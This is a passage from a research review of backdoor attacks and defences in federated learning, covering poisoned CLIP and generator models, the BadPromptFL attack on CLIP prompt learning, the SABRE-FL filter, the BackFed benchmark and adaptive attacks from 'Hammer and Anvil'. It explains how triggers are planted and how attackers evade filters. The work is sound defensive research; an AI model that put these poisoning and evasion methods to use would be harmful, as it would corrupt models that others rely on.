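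Gai and colleagues describe CLIP's representations as "backdoor-free" but did not test CLIP-Fed with a poisoned CLIP. A backdoor in CLIP might not spread to the global model, because a backdoored CLIP behaves normally on images without its trigger, and the server gives it only generated images. The risk is higher if the generated images happen to contain the trigger. That is unlikely for an attacker's secret patch, but more plausible for an accidental backdoor based on a pattern common on the web.

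### Poisoned generators

A compromised generator is a more direct threat, because the server trains the global model on its output. Three related papers tested this in systems where the server uses foundation models (large, general-purpose pretrained models) to create training data. In each, all the clients are honest, but the attacker gets a language model to produce some examples with a trigger and a wrong label, or image descriptions that lead to such examples.

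In the first, described in *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the server trained an initial model on 10,000 generated examples and then ran ordinary federated training for 50 rounds. The attack success rate (ASR) was 78.6% on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 100 clients, and above 93% in every text test. The text figures somewhat overstate the attack's effect, because on movie reviews, which have only two possible labels, the ASR was already between 11% and 42% without an attack.

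In *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Li, Wu and Wang (2023) studied clients that can't average their parameters because their network architectures differ, so they share predictions on a common generated dataset instead. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, the ASR was 84% with 50 clients and 87% with five, and accuracy fell by about five percentage points. The attack was less reliable on non-IID news articles, where the ASR was 72% with 50 clients but only 20% with five.

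The third system is the closest to CLIP-Fed, because its server trains on generated data in every round. Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, used the data both to create the initial model and to distil the clients' models into a shared one. On CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and a Dirichlet alpha of 0.1, the attack success rate was 93.5%, and accuracy fell by less than one point. A conventional attack by a malicious client reached only 8.1% in the same system, compared with 7.6% without any attack.

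Seven existing defences did little to stop the compromised generator. In that test, the attack success rate was still 71.6% after pruning and at least 89.5% under the other six, including Krum. Most of them look for unusual client updates, but here every client trains honestly on clean data.

Li and colleagues also tested the two uses of the generated data separately. With ten clients and IID data, the ASR fell to about 10% when they poisoned only the data for the initial model. When they poisoned only the data for later rounds, the ASR took 40 rounds to reach 80%. They attribute the first result to the clients' clean local training, but the server also retrained on clean generated images in every round, which may have helped to remove the backdoor. If so, the result supports CLIP-Fed's approach, provided that the generator produces clean images.

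CLIP-Fed might also resist a bad generator better than these systems do. They distil from the clients' models, which already contain the backdoor, whereas CLIP-Fed distils from CLIP, whose predictions would probably differ from the wrong labels.

The server's operator can also look at the generated images, which isn't possible with clients' data. If 20% of the images in nine of ten equal classes have a trigger and a wrong label, 18% of the whole dataset is poisoned, and a random sample of 20 images will include at least one poisoned image 98% of the time. In the test with different architectures, poisoning 5% of each class was enough for an ASR of about 75%. At that rate, a random sample of 100 images would include a poisoned one 99% of the time. Even if the trigger is invisible, a person can see that the label is wrong, as long as the classes are easy to tell apart.

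### Where CLIP is a poor guide

CLIP-Fed's tests used only CIFAR images, which show everyday things such as cars and frogs. CLIP is much less accurate on specialised subjects. The table shows results from *BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) for ViT-B/16, a medium-sized version of CLIP. The last two columns show its accuracy after clients adapted it together, using six labelled examples per class and with no attack. In the non-IID test, each client held different classes.

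| Images | Zero-shot | Adapted, IID | Adapted, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech-101) | 92.9% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Human actions (UCF101) | 66.8% | 85.6% | 79.3% |
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 65.3% | 82.2% | 75.7% |
| Satellite photos (EuroSAT) | 47.5% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| Textures (DTD) | 43.1% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Aircraft models (FGVC Aircraft) | 24.7% | 42.8% | 36.3% |

CLIP is also known to perform poorly on medical images. Industrial inspection is likely to be difficult too, since captioned web photos rarely show hairline cracks in machine parts, and CLIP hasn't learned what a company's part numbers refer to.

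How much a wrong answer from CLIP matters depends on the training loss. CLIP-Fed's final loss combines the correct label $y$ with CLIP's probabilities $q_c$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of CLIP's part. For a single image, the loss is lowest when the global model's probabilities are

$$p_c = \frac{\mathbf{1}[c=y]+\beta q_c}{1+\beta},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[c=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose CLIP gives an aircraft's correct model 25% and a similar model 60%. With $\beta = 1$, the global model learns to give them 62.5% and 30%, so the correct answer still wins. CLIP's mistake would prevail only if $\beta$ were above $1/(0.60-0.25)$, or about 2.9. With $\beta$ at 1 or below, CLIP can make the global model less certain, but it can't overrule a correct label.

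The label may be wrong, though. If the generator produces a Boeing 737-700 when prompted for a 737-800, the server trains on a mislabelled image, and CLIP is unlikely to detect the error. CLIP-Fed's feature alignment also works poorly for classes this similar, because if CLIP's text features for two class names are almost identical, the pull towards the right class and the push away from the other nearly cancel.

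A server could use a newer and stronger model than CLIP, which dates from 2021. That would improve coverage, but the operator would still need some labelled examples of the task to check that the new model was good enough.

### Why not use CLIP instead of the federated model?

On CIFAR-10, CLIP alone is more accurate than the global model that CLIP-Fed protects. An operator could deploy CLIP and avoid malicious clients altogether.

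CLIP may be too large or too slow for many devices, but that is only a reason to train a smaller model, which the server could perhaps do without any clients. ResNet-18, the network in CLIP-Fed's tests, has about 11 million parameters, while vision-language models often have hundreds of millions. At four bytes per parameter, ResNet-18 takes up 44 megabytes, compared with 1.6 gigabytes for a model with 400 million parameters. The difference matters on a phone or a cheap camera, although Gai and colleagues did not measure speed or memory use.

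Clients are worth involving when their data provides information that CLIP lacks. On the satellite photos in the table, for example, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 82.3% once clients had contributed labelled examples. Clients are also worth involving for specialised classes and for private data unlike anything on the web.

CLIP is a less reliable guide on tasks where the clients add more. It is most reliable on tasks such as CIFAR-10, where they add least. CLIP-guided defences therefore seem best suited to tasks in between, such as recognising car models, where CLIP is right about two-thirds of the time but clients can still improve on it. CLIP-Fed has no published results on such a task.

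### When clients adapt CLIP together

In federated prompt learning, CLIP itself is the model that people use, and clients train only the prompt $V$, a few vectors that go in front of each class name. The probability of class $i$ for an image $x$ is

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),\,g(V,c_i))/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),\,g(V,c_j))/\tau)},$$

where $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ is the text encoder, $c_i$ is the name of class $i$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. A prompt of four vectors with 512 entries each has only 2,048 numbers.

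The prompt contains few numbers, but they are enough for a backdoor because they influence the text features of every class. A malicious client can therefore move the target label's features closer to those of triggered images. In Zhang and colleagues' BadPromptFL attack, malicious clients train the prompt and a faint noise trigger together, and the server then averages their prompts with those of honest clients.

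Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on eight datasets, with every client taking part in all 100 rounds. With a ViT-B/16 image encoder, the ASR ranged from 63% to 97% on IID data and from 68% to nearly 100% on non-IID data. It was at least as high on non-IID data for every dataset, so skew gave no protection with this encoder. Results with ResNet-50 were mixed. On pet photos, the ASR was 63% on IID data but only 32% on non-IID data. The attack barely changed accuracy on satellite photos, which was 82.3% on IID data both with and without the attack.

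Existing defences gave uneven protection. The table shows ASR, then accuracy, for three of the datasets with ViT-B/16. "Multi-metric" is a filter that combines several measures of how unusual an update is.

| Defence | Flowers | Satellite photos | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | – / 71.3% | – / 47.5% | – / 66.8% |
| FedAvg | 95.5% / 94.8% | 99.5% / 75.2% | 95.4% / 77.6% |
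| Multi-Krum | 94.1% / 93.7% | 93.3% / 77.4% | 97.1% / 78.1% |
| FoolsGold | 4.4% / 57.3% | 35.1% / 42.1% | 6.7% / 52.5% |
| Multi-metric | 87.8% / 92.5% | 6.2% / 76.8% | 42.6% / 77.3% |

FoolsGold blocked most of the attack on two of these datasets, but on all three it left the model less accurate than unadapted CLIP, so the operator would have done better to deploy CLIP unchanged. The multi-metric filter worked well on satellite photos with ViT-B/16, but with ResNet-50 the attack success rate on the same photos was 99.9%.

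Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor in any of the four models that Zhang and colleagues checked. It searches for small patterns, but this trigger changes the whole image very slightly.

### How SABRE-FL filters clients

*SABRE-FL* proposes a filter designed for prompt learning. It doesn't compare clients with one another or use clean examples of the task. Instead, it looks for signs of a trigger in the features that CLIP extracts from clients' images:

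1. Before training begins, the server takes photos from an unrelated public dataset, Caltech-101, and adds simulated triggers to some of them.
2. It runs all the photos through CLIP's image encoder and trains a small network, the detector, to distinguish the features of clean and triggered photos.
3. In each round, every client sends its prompt along with the CLIP features of its training images.
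4. The server runs the detector on these features and calculates the share of each client's images that it flags. A client with 12 flagged images out of 40 scores 0.3.
5. It excludes the $m$ most suspicious clients, where $m$ is the assumed number of attackers, and averages the other prompts.

The method assumes that a trigger moves an image's features by at least some minimum distance. That isn't enough to make triggered images recognisable, because if clean images have feature values of 0 and 1 and the trigger adds 1, a triggered image can have the same value as a clean one. So the detector also has to separate triggered images from clean ones on the Caltech photos, and the separation has to carry over to other kinds of image. In tests on five other datasets, the detector was more than 90% accurate.

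With 25% of clients malicious, the attack success rate on those five datasets was 1.1% to 7.6% under SABRE-FL, 3.2% to 16.4% under FLAME, and 16.3% to 93.9% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

### Skewed data and what the filter needs

The results were much worse under strong label skew. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) at different Dirichlet alphas, first averaged over five datasets and then for aircraft models alone.

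| Alpha | Average, no defence | Average, SABRE-FL | Aircraft, no defence | Aircraft, SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 32.0% | 4.6% | 86.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 28.8% | 11.7% | 85.0% | 33.0% |
| 0.5 | 39.2% | 11.6% | 85.7% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 42.5% | 29.1% | 86.7% | 83.9% |
| 0.1 | 37.6% | 31.8% | 81.3% | 89.6% |

At alpha = 0.1, the filter stopped very little of the attack on average, and on aircraft the ASR was higher with the filter than without it. The jump to 33.0% at alpha = 0.7 suggests that results also vary considerably between runs.

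This is surprising, because the filter doesn't need clients to be alike. One possible cause is how the server ranks clients. *SABRE-FL* describes two versions of the ranking rule, one based on the share of a client's images that are flagged and the other on the number. If a Dirichlet split gives clients different amounts of data, ranking by number penalises large clients. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of an honest client's 1,000 images, that client has 50 flagged images. A malicious client with 60 images, half of them triggered, has about 30, so the server would exclude the honest client first.

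The server also has to guess the number of attackers. If it excludes two of eight clients in every round, it excludes two honest ones whenever nobody is attacking. Excluding one or two honest clients did little harm to accuracy in the paper's tests, but under strong skew those clients might be the only ones with certain classes. Guessing too low lets attackers through. On textures, the attack success rate rose from 11.3% with one missed attacker to 25.5% with four.

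The auxiliary photos are easy to obtain, and the choice of dataset seems to matter little. A detector trained on flower photos kept the ASR between 0.2% and 6.1%. The simulated triggers are a bigger limitation, because the server made them with the same method as the attackers. The filter still worked when the attackers' noise was half or twice the usual strength, though the ASR on aircraft reached 17.2% with the stronger noise. The tests didn't include other kinds of trigger, such as a patch or a pair of sunglasses.

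The filter also relies on malicious clients to send the features of the images they trained on. A client that sent only the features of its clean images would look honest.

Honest clients give up some privacy when they send CLIP features to the server. *SABRE-FL* argues that these features reveal less than raw images or gradients, though it acknowledges that some risk remains. But the features are enough for zero-shot classification, so the server can compare each one with any sentence, such as "a photo of a passport", and learn roughly what the client's images show.

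## Do the defences hold up in independent tests and against attackers who know them?

The defences mostly do not hold up. When outside researchers tested them, a filter that did well on one dataset or attack often failed on another. *Hammer and Anvil* tested seven defences against attackers who knew the defence, and the attackers broke all seven using one to four malicious clients out of 20. Three combinations of a filter and a repair step withstood the same attackers, but these combinations need clean data on the server and a filter that can recognise honest clients.

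### BackFed's results

Dao and colleagues built the BackFed benchmark to test attacks and defences under the same conditions. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 100 clients hold data split at a Dirichlet alpha of 0.5, and ten of them are malicious. The server picks ten clients at random each round. It has no clean data, so the benchmark leaves out FLTrust. The attack lasts 300 rounds, starting once the model has converged. The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over the last 30.

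For filters, Dao and colleagues also report precision, the share of rejected updates that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious updates that the filter rejects. They calculate both only over rounds with at least one malicious client. In those rounds, about 15% of the clients are malicious on average, so a filter that rejected updates at random would have a precision of about 15%.

The table includes two attacks with optimised triggers, A3FL and IBA. IBA trains a network to generate its trigger. DeepSight is a filter that inspects and clusters the clients' models.

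| Defence | Precision, fixed patch | Recall, fixed patch | ASR, fixed patch | ASR, A3FL | ASR, IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | – | – | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100% |
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 84.2% | 99.6% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 68.2% | 96.9% | 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% | 66.6% | 81.6% | 17.2% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% | 60.5% | 100% |

FLAME did worse against the fixed patch than using no defence at all. About 96% of the updates it rejected came from honest clients, and it let through nearly 90% of the malicious ones, which gave the attackers a larger share of the average.

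Multi-Krum did best, but Dao and colleagues gave it the exact number of malicious clients in each round. It rejected that many updates, so each malicious update it missed meant that it rejected an honest one instead, which is why its precision and recall are equal. A real server would have to guess the number of malicious clients. If it rejected two updates in every round, it would discard 600 during the attack, but only about 300 malicious updates would arrive, so at least half of the rejected updates would be honest.

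IBA reached a 100% attack success rate (ASR) under all of these filters. The paper concludes that optimised triggers defeat every filter, although BackdoorIndicator held A3FL to 17.2%. Filtering can't fully stop optimised triggers because they partly work on a clean model. Dao and colleagues measured ASRs of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning.

The ranking of the defences also depends on how the attackers take part. The fixed-patch attack had a success rate (ASR) of 82.6% against the trimmed mean and 5.1% against original Krum. When the attackers instead sent scaled-up updates in a single round, the ASR fell to 0.8% against the trimmed mean and rose to 75.8% against Krum. The trimmed mean discards extreme values, which stops a few huge updates but not ordinary-looking ones sent repeatedly. Dao and colleagues explain that Krum failed because the scaled updates were far from the honest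 ones but close to one another.

### A different ranking on handwriting

On FEMNIST, with 3,550 clients, the filters' ranking changed again. Multi-Krum's precision against the fixed patch fell to 26.3%, even though it was still given the number of attackers. DeepSight's precision rose to 58.1% and its recall to 93.7%. FLAME caught 69.4% of malicious updates, six times the share it caught on CIFAR-10.

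The appendix with these results also gives false-positive rates in rounds without attackers. FLAME rejected 39.3% of honest clients, DeepSight 25.6% and BackdoorIndicator 99.1%. The model's accuracy was 61.3% with BackdoorIndicator and 74.8% with FedAvg. Multi-Krum rejected no honest clients, but only because it was given the number of attackers, which was zero.

Some aggregation rules also greatly reduced accuracy when there was no attack. Accuracy was 54.1% with the median, 27.9% with RLR and 10.2% with FoolsGold. RLR was the only aggregation rule that noticeably weakened IBA on CIFAR-10, lowering its ASR to 60.8%, but a model with 27.9% accuracy is of little use.

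### Errors in the attacks themselves

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Dao and colleagues report that bugs in the official code of several attacks made the attacks look stronger in published results than they are. In the earlier version, they report that A3FL's code allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and that the attack became much weaker once they corrected this. They also report there that Neurotoxin's code used the same data to train and test the backdoor.

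A defence that failed against one of these attacks might have stopped a realistic version of it. Most of the attacks need so much extra training that a server could block them by setting a deadline for updates. Dao and colleagues warn that their own versions of attacks and defences may contain errors too. They also warn that FLAME is sensitive to its clustering settings.

### What a single alpha cannot show

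Dao and colleagues list robustness to different levels of skew among their criteria, but they report no results that vary it. They acknowledge that an alpha of 0.5 may not reflect real differences, such as those between organisations. Without a test on IID data, readers cannot tell whether FLAME failed because honest clients differed or because the attack was subtle. The results also don't show how much skew Multi-Krum could tolerate.

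In *Breaking the Illusion*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine filters under several kinds and degrees of skew. Of the 100 clients, 30% were malicious and 25 took part in each round, and the attack used a split trigger. They counted a defence as successful if the ASR was below 20% and main-task accuracy was at most three percentage points lower than under FedAvg.

On CIFAR-10, FLAME and FreqFed succeeded in most settings but failed at alpha = 0.1, where their ASRs were 91.9% and 93.5%, respectively. When Ye and colleagues increased the skew in small steps, FLAME began to fail once alpha dropped below about 0.4. FLTrust did poorly on non-IID data in general. Its ASR stayed above 92%, and it typically caught only about half of the malicious clients.

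The kind of skew mattered as much as the degree. FoolsGold worked when clients had the same mix of classes but different amounts of data or image noise. It failed under label skew, where malicious clients also have different classes from one another, so their updates are no longer similar.

A defence can also succeed on one split and fail on another when both look severe. FLAME succeeded when every client held exactly two classes, but failed on a Dirichlet split with alpha = 0.1. The Dirichlet split concentrates each class on the equivalent of about ten clients, compared with 20 in the two-class split, and its clients hold very different amounts of data. Either difference could explain the failure.

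Domain skew had little effect in these tests. Adding noise to clients' images hardly changed the results, and most filters worked on FEMNIST. Ye and colleagues describe these as simple cases that fall far short of real-world conditions. Domain skew may do much more harm when clients' images differ more, as in the earlier test on digits from four sources, where FLAME failed.

A filter can fail on a harder task even without skew. Almost all the defences failed on CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but far more images and more variety. One of them, FLShield, failed even on IID data. Failures were also more common with larger networks.

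### Five tests of FLAME at the same alpha

FLAME's results on CIFAR-10 vary widely at the same alpha of 0.5. The first row is an average over three attacks, and each of the other rows is for a single attack.

| Test | Malicious clients | Clients in each round | ASR under FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abacha and colleagues | 20% | 20 of 20 | 1.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | 30% | 25 of 100 | below 20% |
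| Lian and colleagues | 4% | 10 of 100 | 27.7% |
| Ding and colleagues | 20% | 25 of 50 | 78.3% |
| Dao and colleagues | 10% | 10 of 100 | 84.2% |

The ASR doesn't rise with the share of malicious clients. Differences in how long the attackers trained may partly explain this. In the first and third tests, malicious clients made more than twice as many passes over their data as honest clients. Ye and colleagues found that longer malicious training makes an attack easier to detect. When each client held two classes, FLAME failed against attackers who made one pass and succeeded against those who made three or more.

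A higher share of poisoned data had a similar effect. FoolsGold failed in the two-class setting when attackers poisoned 20% of their data but succeeded at 40%. Testing only against aggressive attackers can therefore make a filter look better than it is.

Results from a central server also don't carry over to clients that exchange models directly. Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, tested 13 defences among 20 clients, each connected to ten others, with 15% of the clients malicious. With a central server for comparison, Multi-Krum and FLAME kept the ASR to roughly 16% to 21%. Without a server, the tested defences failed at the same share of attackers, especially when clients' data differed.

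A client in such a network receives models only from its neighbours. With three malicious clients in total, an honest client could have all three among its ten neighbours, so 30% of the models it receives would be malicious. Bouchiha and colleagues report the highest ASR among the honest clients, which exposes a badly compromised client that an average could hide.

### Large and small deviations

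The trimmed mean stopped large malicious updates and missed small ones. *Hammer and Anvil* builds a theory of backdoor defences on this kind of difference. It measures how far an attack deviates from honest training by

$$\delta = \left\|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i\in H}T(w,d_i)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in M}T(w,d_i\cup b_i)\right]\right\|,$$

where $T(w,d)$ is the update that results from training the global model $w$ on data $d$. There are $n$ clients, of which $m$ are malicious. $H$ and $M$ are the honest and malicious groups, $d_i$ is a client's ordinary data, and $b_i$ contains a malicious client's backdoored examples. The deviation $\delta$ is therefore the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one.

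Suppose the average honest update is (1, 0) and the average malicious update is (1, 0.5). The deviation is 0.5. If the attackers multiply their updates by ten, the malicious average becomes (10, 5) and the deviation rises to about 10.3.

The theory sorts defences into two types, each with a threshold:

- Filters and robust aggregation rules (the "anvil") remove any backdoor with a deviation above $\delta_1$, because such updates stand out or have limited influence.
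- Repair methods such as fine-tuning (the "hammer") remove any backdoor with a deviation below $\delta_2$, because a small change is easy to undo without damaging the model.

An attacker can evade a filter by keeping the attack's deviation below $\delta_1$, or evade a repair method by keeping it above $\delta_2$. When both defences are used, an attack gets through only if its deviation is between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$. If $\delta_1 = 5$ and $\delta_2 = 3$, for example, an attack with a deviation of 4 gets through. If a stronger repair method raises $\delta_2$ to 6, no deviation evades both defences.

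*Hammer and Anvil* conjectures that some pair of defences leaves no gap. Experiments support this, but it is unproved. The argument for the two thresholds is also informal and assumes that most clients are honest.

Skewed data make the filter's threshold less certain. The theory assumes that all clients' ordinary data come from one distribution, and $\delta$ doesn't measure how much honest clients differ from one another. In the earlier ten-client example, the deviation was 0.45 in both cases, but Krum selected a malicious update only when the honest updates were far apart. Greater variation among honest clients can therefore raise $\delta_1$ and create a gap that did not exist on IID data.

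### What attackers who knew the defence achieved

The attacker in *Hammer and Anvil* knows the aggregation rule, its settings and every honest update in the round before sending its own. The paper assumes this much knowledge, which few real attackers could have, because a defence that survives such an attacker should also survive weaker ones. It counts a defence as broken if the attack success rate (ASR) reaches 50%.

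On IID CIFAR-10 data with 20 clients, one malicious client broke Krum, a limit on update length, and fine-tuning alone. Two broke FLAME and both versions of median-of-means, which averages updates in groups and takes the median of those averages. Four broke Multi-Metrics, a filter that combines three distance measures. With eight malicious clients, the ASR was above 98% under all seven defences. The researchers also designed attacks for six other defences, including AlignIns, but did not run them, so their claim that those defences also fail is a prediction.

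The attack in *Bypassing Krum*, which was also designed for a particular defence, reached an attack success rate of 99.95% on MNIST and more than 98% on EMNIST, with little loss of accuracy on MNIST.

*Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) reports that two older attacks designed for IID data became much more effective when adjusted to the variation among non-IID clients, and often did better than attacks designed for non-IID data. The paper covers Byzantine attacks in general rather than backdoors, but its results suggest that testing a defence against an unchanged old attack can make the defence look too strong.

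### Combining a filter with clipped fine-tuning

For the repair step, *Hammer and Anvil* adapts super-fine-tuning, which trains a finished model on clean data with a learning rate that is sometimes very high. The high rate often produced huge gradients that destroyed federated models, so clipped super-fine-tuning limits the length of each gradient. The server makes 100 passes over its clean data and keeps the version of the model with the highest accuracy on ordinary inputs.

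The table shows how three filters performed alone and with this repair step. The first two columns give the smallest number of malicious clients, out of 20, that broke each filter when it was used alone. The last two give ASR and main-task accuracy for each filter combined with the repair step, with eight malicious clients. All results are averages over three runs.

| Filter | Broken alone by, IID | Broken alone by, alpha = 0.5 | With repair, IID | With repair, alpha = 0.5 |
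|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | 4 | 13.7% / 74.9% | 12.6% / 70.1% |
| Krum | 1 | 1 | 26.9% / 76.0% | 19.9% / 73.3% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 2 | 35.5% / 79.6% | 37.9% / 74.3% |

None of the three combinations broke, even with 40% of the clients malicious. Moderate skew hardly changed the attack success rates against them. It had no consistent effect on the filters alone, making FLAME harder to break and Multi-Metrics easier.

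The number of malicious clients needed to break the defence depended on the filter. A limit on update length with the same fine-tuning step broke at four. Median-of-means with fine-tuning still broke at two, the same number as without it.

The 50% limit is generous. At alpha = 0.5, ordinary mistakes would produce an ASR of only about 3% for the Multi-Metrics combination, so its ASR of 37.9% means much of the backdoor still works. Ye and colleagues, who set a 20% limit on ASR, would not count any of the three IID results as a success. Krum and Multi-Metrics exceed that limit, and all three combinations are at least five percentage points less accurate than the undefended model, which reached 84.6% with eight attackers.

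The repair step again requires clean server data. The server held 2,000 correctly labelled images, 4% of the training set and 20 times the size of FLTrust's root dataset. The method assumes these images come from the same distribution as the clients' data. The researchers varied the number of images but report no test with server data that were biased or lacked a class.

The tests also don't rule out stronger attacks. The attackers adapted to the filter but not directly to the fine-tuning. The researchers argue that the best attack on the filter is also the best attack on the filter and fine-tuning together, because it deviates as much as the filter allows. But two updates with the same deviation could differ in how well they survive fine-tuning. The tests with existing attacks did not include A3FL or IBA, whose triggers partly work on a clean model.

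### What a test under skew needs to report

A useful test would vary both the kind and the degree of skew. It would include IID data, moderate and severe label skew, clients with different amounts of data, and images from different sources. Each setting also needs a run without a defence, because skew can weaken the attack itself, as it did with A3FL in Qin and colleagues' tests. A low ASR on very skewed data may therefore not be due to the defence.

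Evaluations should report false-positive rates for rounds with and without attackers, and which clients the filter rejects. With 90 honest clients, a filter with a 10% false-positive rate could reject each client in one round out of ten, so the model still learns from everyone, or it could reject the same nine every round, so the model never learns from their data. Abacha and colleagues report false-positive rates below 10% for FedSurrogate, but an average like this doesn't show whether the same clients are rejected each time.

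Tests should also report accuracy on the classes that the fewest clients hold, because a model can fail on these classes with little change in overall accuracy. Ye and colleagues allow overall accuracy to drop by up to three percentage points, so a model could stop recognising three of CIFAR-100's classes and still pass.

In a test, the server should select clients at random, and the defence should not know how many are malicious. Both conditions affect the results. In Dao and colleagues' tests with random selection, a split trigger reached an ASR of 37.8% under FedAvg, compared with 58.2% for a whole patch. The split trigger became stronger when they made all the attackers take part together, as the original study of that attack had done. Random selection also produces some rounds with several attackers and others with none, which a filter that always rejects a fixed number can't handle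 well.

Tests should include at least one attacker who knows the defence and adjusts to the skew in clients' data. *Hammer and Anvil* tested a combination of Multi-Metrics and fine-tuning. An ordinary patch attack with eight malicious clients had an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.1%, while an attacker who knew the filter reached 35.5%. CLIP-Fed's published results include no attacker who knows the defence, so its low ASRs are comparable only with the 3.1%.

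Split triggers need a separate check because Lian and colleagues found that each piece may work by itself. Their results also varied between runs. A split trigger often either worked or failed completely, which an average over a few runs can hide. Tusar and Sazid handle such variation well by comparing defences on matching runs and testing whether the differences are statistically significant. They also scale the inputs using only training data, so that no information from the test set leaks into training.

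Averages over rounds can be just as misleading. In Dao and colleagues' fixed-patch test on CIFAR-10, RLR's ASR averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds of the attack but had peaked at 100%. A model released at that peak would have contained a fully working backdoor.
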